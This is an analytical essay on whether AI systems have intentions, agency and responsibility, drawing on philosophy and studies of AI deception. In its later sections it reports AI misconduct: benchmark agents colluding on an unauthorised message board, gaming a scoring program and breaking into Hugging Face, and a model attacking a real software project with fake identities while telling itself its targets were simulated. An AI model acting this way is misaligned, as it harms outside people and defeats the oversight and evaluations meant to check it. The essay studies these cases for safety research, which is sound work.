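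The exact version concerns policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. An agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes Y, in circumstances W, if it could have followed another policy π′ such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in W as π would have made it)

and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy this. EU stands for expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent, weighted by their probability.

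Suppose that, to the warehouse robot, a full battery is worth 10, the walk itself is worth −1, and scratching the floor with its feet is worth 0. Walking is then worth 9 overall. The table shows what staying put would be worth if various results were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed if the robot stays put | Value of staying | At least 9? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| Scratches on the floor | 0 | No |
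| A full battery | 10 | Yes |
| A full battery and scratches | 10 | Yes, but the battery alone is enough |

The robot intends to fill its battery but doesn't intend to scratch the floor. On nights when a guard carries it to the charger whatever it does, it doesn't intentionally fill its battery. A robot also intends the means to its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and if it must first resist someone who tries to switch it off, it intends to resist.

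Since researchers usually can't read a system's utilities, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition. A system intends an outcome, in this version, if it behaves differently once someone has guaranteed that outcome. They apply this test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of one of these agents, the agent still ran on to the end of the level, so it had not been trying to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course.

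The behavioural version can go wrong with language models, because telling a model that something has happened may also affect its answer in other ways. A user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin, and it told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had been trying to get him an ambulance. In another test, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had wanted him to learn how to make explosives. The extra sentence far more likely drew attention to what the text was about.

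Sehon's test of an agent's goals also asked what the agent would have done in other circumstances, and the new definition has one of the same difficulties. Suppose that the medicine is worth 10 to the woman, the exercise 3, and the walk itself −1, so that going out is worth 12. Staying at home would be worth only 10 if the medicine were guaranteed, but 13 if the exercise were guaranteed too. By the definition, she therefore intends both. Yet she may have gone out only for the medicine. The definition identifies what made the walk worthwhile for her, which doesn't meet Davidson's challenge.

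It also assumes that the agent has made a decision. In one of the paper's examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues say that Louis didn't intend this death because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. But if he had recognised his uncle a second earlier and still lost control, he would not have killed him intentionally either, because, like Davidson's climber, he would not have decided to do what his body did.

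### Looking inside, and arguing from explanation

On this definition, a system's intentions don't depend on how it works inside. The philosopher Iwan Williams has compared representations inside language models with philosophers' accounts of intentions, and finds them intention-like in many respects but different from human intentions in important ones. Claude's advance plan for a rhyme is a good candidate for such a representation, but it covered only one line of verse, whereas the woman can plan her errand days ahead.

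Christian List, whose account of difference-making causes answered Kim's exclusion argument, sets three conditions for free will in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). A system must be an intentional agent, have alternatives to choose from, and have goals and beliefs that make the difference to what it does. He argues that a system that meets the first condition also meets the second. To explain a vote by the voter's preferences, a political scientist has to assume that the voter faced several options, compared them and picked one on that basis. If we need explanations of this kind for an AI system, we have good reason to think that it has options too.

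For the third condition, suppose that the agent upstairs changes the date format and leaves the time zone alone. Suppose also that it would have changed the time zone if it had found the fault there, and that small differences in the network's activity would not have changed what it did. Then its action depended on what it had found out about the program, not on the exact numbers that carried the information.

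Dennett equates being an agent with being predictable as one. List instead treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence of agency, much as the success of explanations that invoke gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He doesn't claim that any current AI system has free will. If one did, he would ascribe free will to the agent as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as we ascribe it to a person and not to her brain.

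The argument is weakest where it moves from what an explanation assumes to what the system can do. When we explain a chess computer's move, we assume that other moves were legal and that the program rated them lower, but not that it could have played one of them in exactly that state. In reply to worries about determinism, List says that the relevant possibilities belong to the level at which we describe agents. But then a chess computer seems to have a little free will, and List accepts that free will may come in degrees. Anyone who thinks this attributes free will too readily will want to add a condition for having it.

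### Sampling, commitment and staying alive

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) adds the condition that an agent must be able to commit itself. The argument is about systems based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own.
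3. Transformer-based systems have neither.

Conclusion: they are not morally responsible for anything.

To support the third step, Keshet compares a model to a thermometer. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction, not a mistake on the thermometer's part. A model gives every possible next word (or part of a word) a probability, and a program then usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet denies that this variation is choice, since chance doesn't make anyone the author of a result.

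That is right, but an operator can turn the sampling off, so that the program always takes the most likely word, and the agent may still fix the invoices. If anything in the system resembles choosing, it is the computation that produces the probabilities. Keshet holds that this computation captures only statistical patterns in language, because developers train the model to predict text. Millière and Buckner call such reasoning the "redescription fallacy", because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. The same reasoning would imply that a dog eating its food is only trying to reproduce, since evolution favours animals that reproduce. It also overlooks the training that comes after the model has learned to predict text.

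The point about commitment is harder to answer. The woman's father can hold her to what she told him. Keshet observes that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no way to reconcile the two. An AI agent can stick to a stated plan through a long task, but another copy of the same model, running separately, may have no access to that plan, and it isn't obvious which copy anyone could hold to it. Even so, the conclusion is about moral responsibility, and Steward thinks that her dog acts although it isn't morally responsible either.

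Philosophers who connect agency with life offer a more radical denial. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set three conditions for being an agent and illustrate them with a bacterium that swims towards sugar.

- *Individuality:* it produces and maintains itself as something separate from its surroundings. The bacterium makes its own membrane.
- *Normativity:* its own activity determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar keeps the bacterium going and poison breaks it down.
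- *Interactional asymmetry:* it is itself the source of its dealings with the world, and isn't merely pushed about.

They argue that a language model fails the first two and meets the third only in part. People build and maintain it, and nothing it writes helps keep it in existence. Its developers decide what counts as success. It does nothing until a prompt arrives, although memory, tools and planning can make it less passive. They compare a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to remember what he is doing.

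The warehouse robot meets only some of these conditions. Unlike the language model, it depends on its own behaviour, because it will stop working if it fails to reach its charger. But engineers chose to make it return, and it can't grow new parts. On this account the bacterium is an agent and the robot is not, although the robot's route may be far more flexible. That will seem right to someone who thinks goals must matter to whatever pursues them. But if the question is whether "it is going to its charger" explains the route, it is hard to see why the robot should have to build its own parts.

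People also do many things that don't keep them alive, such as fetching someone else's medicine. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that a person's habits and projects form a second identity, which she maintains by acting on it. They had seen no language model they could say this about. Their remark that ChatGPT never notices a mistake unless someone prompts it is less convincing now. An agent that runs the program, finds the wrong date and tries again does respond to its failure, though they might answer that the software around the model supplies the prompt.

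### Chimpanzees and scheming

Other critics leave the nature of agency aside and question the evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares recent studies of whether AI systems "scheme" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes a human language. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers didn't intend. In one of the ape studies, the psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to make sentences in sign language, but when he studied the films he concluded that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made. The paper finds the same faults in both fields: a readiness to see human traits in other agents, too much reliance on anecdote, and the lack of a strong theory of what the evidence would have to show.

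The comparison with Nim is a good reason to distrust a striking transcript on its own, but a weaker reason to distrust the whole inquiry, because researchers can do things with a model that nobody could do with Nim. They can return it to the exact state it was in before it did something strange, change one sentence, and run it again a hundred times. Summerfield and colleagues recommend more rigorous research, not an end to it.

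### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) shows that behaviour can look deceitful even when it was not selected for its effect on anyone's beliefs. His example is a program that prints whether it will trade on insider information and whether it will admit this to the user, with a separate coin toss determining each answer. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and won't admit it. He lists four inferences that researchers should not make without further evidence.

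| What researchers observe | What they may wrongly infer |
|---|---|
| A model reports a choice it made earlier | It had made the choice before anyone asked |
| A model gives a false answer | It favoured the false answer |
| A model favours a false answer | It does so because the answer will mislead someone |
| A model misleads someone to gain an advantage | The aim or the strategy is the model's own |

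Shkolnikov tested each inference on two models with publicly available weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. To test the first inference, he told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten options. The text before that question was the same in every run, so each model had been in the same state each time and could not have chosen 3 in one run and 7 in another. When the text named a secret choice, the models later assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

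For the second, the models were given a log with seven warnings and asked whether there were more than five. Where the sampling rule allowed the false answer, about one response in five was false, and this happened even when the model had rated the true answer higher. Chance produced such an answer, as it produced the coin-tossing program's announcement.

The third experiment used a scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues devised. The model plays Alpha, an automated trader that receives a tip about a merger and trades on it, and a manager called Amy then asks whether it had inside information. The models favoured concealment more strongly if Amy didn't already know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded, and for Gemma it was 59 points with one kind of wording and 8 with the other. Still, the coin-tossing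 program would fail this sort of test, and the result is good evidence that the answer depended partly on whether it could mislead Amy.

The fourth inference is about where the deception came from. Giving Alpha an aim and a motive for concealment had much less effect than telling it outright to hide the source of the tip, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. In a more exploratory comparison, Shkolnikov found that telling Alpha to maximise returns made concealment more likely even when concealment would lose the profit. If the system had really been pursuing profit, the instruction should have made concealment less likely in that case. The instruction may have worked by suggesting what sort of character Alpha was.

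Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and cites Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely rationalises an action and the reason for which someone acts. He argues that in all these experiments the objective could have come from the prompt, the training data or the software that runs the model. He knows of no experiment showing that a deceptive objective was a model's own.

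Davidson's distinction helps with the third inference but apparently not with the fourth. He asked whether a reason caused the action, and did not require the agent to have come up with the reason unaided. The woman is going to the pharmacy because her father telephoned and asked her to. He had the aim first, and her upbringing made her someone who would adopt it, but she is still fetching the medicine for that reason. If an aim has to arise from nothing outside the agent, people have no aims either. Whether an aim organises what a system does is therefore a different question from where the aim came from, though its origin may matter a great deal to someone who wants to remove it.

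### When a model may be playing a part

Alpha is also hard to describe because a model that plays a dishonest trader may not be trying to deceive anyone. An actor who says "I never touched the money" isn't lying to the audience. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why it is hard to tell whether a model is trying to deceive. Anyone who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. We know roughly what a dog wants, so when it walks to an empty bowl we can infer that it expected food. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs.

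In one of their examples, a prompt casts Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini assured the President that everything was safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. When the researchers told it after prompts of this kind that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to being Gemini. But when a prompt identified it as Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. The first kind of prompt seems to have given it a part to play, while the second seems to have changed what it believed. Its false statements are not clearly lies in either case.

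A similar question can arise about a dog, without any role-play. Smith and colleagues describe one that whines at the door as though it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, that is some evidence that it isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs. Researchers can vary a model's situation in the same way, but each change to the prompt may also change what the model takes the situation to be.

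Agents that use tools make this somewhat easier. In conversation a model only produces text, so if it contradicts itself, nothing shows which statement it believes. If an agent reports that a file is empty and then copies three pages from it, the copying is better evidence of what it believes than the report. In the summer of 2026 two groups of agents acted against real organisations, and investigators had to work out why.

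### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, when many of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had done this to steal solutions to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment had produced them. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces part of METR's report, says that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days.

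The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had shared an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents discovered a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days working together to get the test's scoring program to accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 700 agents took part in the attack, and that the investigators reconstructed their motive as wanting to understand how the scoring program worked.

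This motive fits the order of events better than OpenAI's first account. Agents that could already cheat on every task had little need for the solutions, but they needed to know whether the cheat would pass. The two accounts also lead to different predictions. An agent should have kept looking after it found the solutions if it wanted to understand the scoring, but not if it wanted the solutions themselves. Experimenters could test this directly by replaying the episode and giving the agent either the solutions or information about the scoring, a test that follows from Ward and colleagues' definition.

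Without such a replay, any account of the motive relies heavily on the agents' messages and written reasoning, and written reasoning can omit what decided an action. noze adds that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. But more than 70,000 messages are harder to dismiss than a single one, especially since the agents used them to coordinate work they then carried out. A message that other agents act on is closer to Anscombe's shopping list than to an explanation given afterwards.

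Shkolnikov regards the incident as strong evidence of what the agents could do but not of malice or deceptive agency, because OpenAI's prompt supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept calling the model until the task ended. This is a fair objection to the claim that the agents hated Hugging Face. But his own experiments distinguish supplying an objective from supplying a strategy. The objective here was to do well on a test, and nothing suggests that OpenAI also supplied the plan of attacking another company. The plan may have come from patterns in the training data, as he would point out, but nearly everything a model does comes from such patterns.

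### Did Mythos 5 know that its target was real?

AISI had its own incident in the same month. It ran a security exercise 122 times in which several models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI reports that in ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model did this in nine of its 43 runs, that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards Anthropic uses in its generally released models were off. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to compromise a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, but no harm resulted.

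The model's motive seems plain enough, since it was trying to complete the exercise. Deceiving the maintainer was one of its means, so on Ward and colleagues' definition it intended to deceive him, or at least whoever it took him to be. But it is unclear what it took him to be. Anscombe's man intentionally sawed a plank without knowing that it was Smith's. Similarly, if Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, it intentionally attacked a simulated person and unintentionally attacked a real one. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, in August, AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

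AISI then recreated the exercise in simulation, as The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They also edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but the rate of attacks did not fall.

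Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express reports that the model never argued, on equally bad grounds, that a target was real. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that favours conclusions that let the model continue its task.

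These results are hard to explain as an honest mistake. If the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, telling it that he was real should have prevented at least some of the attacks. The model may have read the correction as part of the exercise, as models do with many prompts. But then it should have given the same answer when asked about harm, and it often didn't.

However, as Shkolnikov's first experiment brings out, a question adds text and so puts the model into a new state, and its answer may not reveal what it was relying on during the attack. The replays therefore don't prove that Mythos 5 knew the truth while it attacked, but they do show that its stated belief in a simulation did not control what it did. That belief resembles Adrian's sincere but false explanation of his gift to Betty. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as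 important evidence even when the model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a simulation.

Anthropic ran replays of its own, starting from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The other models were tested under similar conditions, so the situation alone can't explain the attack, and something about Mythos 5 made it much more likely. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar faults in models from other companies, so whatever it is may not be unique to Mythos 5.

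### Prediction, repair and blame

The investigators wanted to know what such agents would do next, how to prevent it and who was at fault, and no single kind of explanation answered all three questions. For prediction, the 83 per cent figure is precise but applies only to runs that start from one point in one transcript. The intentional description, "It is trying to finish the exercise and discounts whatever stands in its way", also applies to situations that nobody has replayed, though it gives no percentage. It suggests, for example, that a sterner warning in the prompt won't be enough. The description was therefore useful for prediction whether or not the model has beliefs in Davidson's sense.

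AISI could make the first repairs without explaining its agents' motives. It had to find out how the agents could reach real people, and internet access is no longer standard in its security tests. AISI argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected. Similarly, a lock on the warehouse door works whatever the robot was trying to do.

"Motivated reasoning" identifies a pattern in a model's behaviour, but to repair the model, engineers need to know which part of the training produced that pattern. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being evaluated. A model that has learned to leave outsiders alone may behave identically, during a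 test, to one that only suspects it is being tested. The two need different repairs, and only a causal account of what changes their behaviour could distinguish them. Part of that account would describe what the model takes its situation to be, so in this case the causal explanation requires an intentional description.

Blame depends most directly on intention, since we judge deliberate deception differently from an honest mistake. Keshet would blame the people who design, run and use AI systems. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, see a gap in this answer. When an agent devises a harmful plan itself, its developers may lack the state of mind that the law requires for fault, its users may be too far from the decision, and the agent can't bear legal duties. They propose scoring systems from 0 to 4 on each of five features (purpose, foresight, volition, commitment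 over time, and coherence) and requiring closer human supervision as the average rises.

Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has yet validated these scores. An average can also hide a low score on the feature that matters most for blame. A system that scored 0 for foresight and full marks for everything else would average 3.2, which is higher than a system that scored 3 on every feature, although only the second could have foreseen the results of its actions. This may matter less for supervision, which the scores are meant to guide.

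In the Mythos 5 case, AISI's staff also made decisions. They chose to leave the internet connection on and to test the model without its usual safeguards. They intended to measure what it could do, not to attack anyone. Whether they were at fault depends on what they could reasonably have foreseen in July, which replaying the model can't establish.
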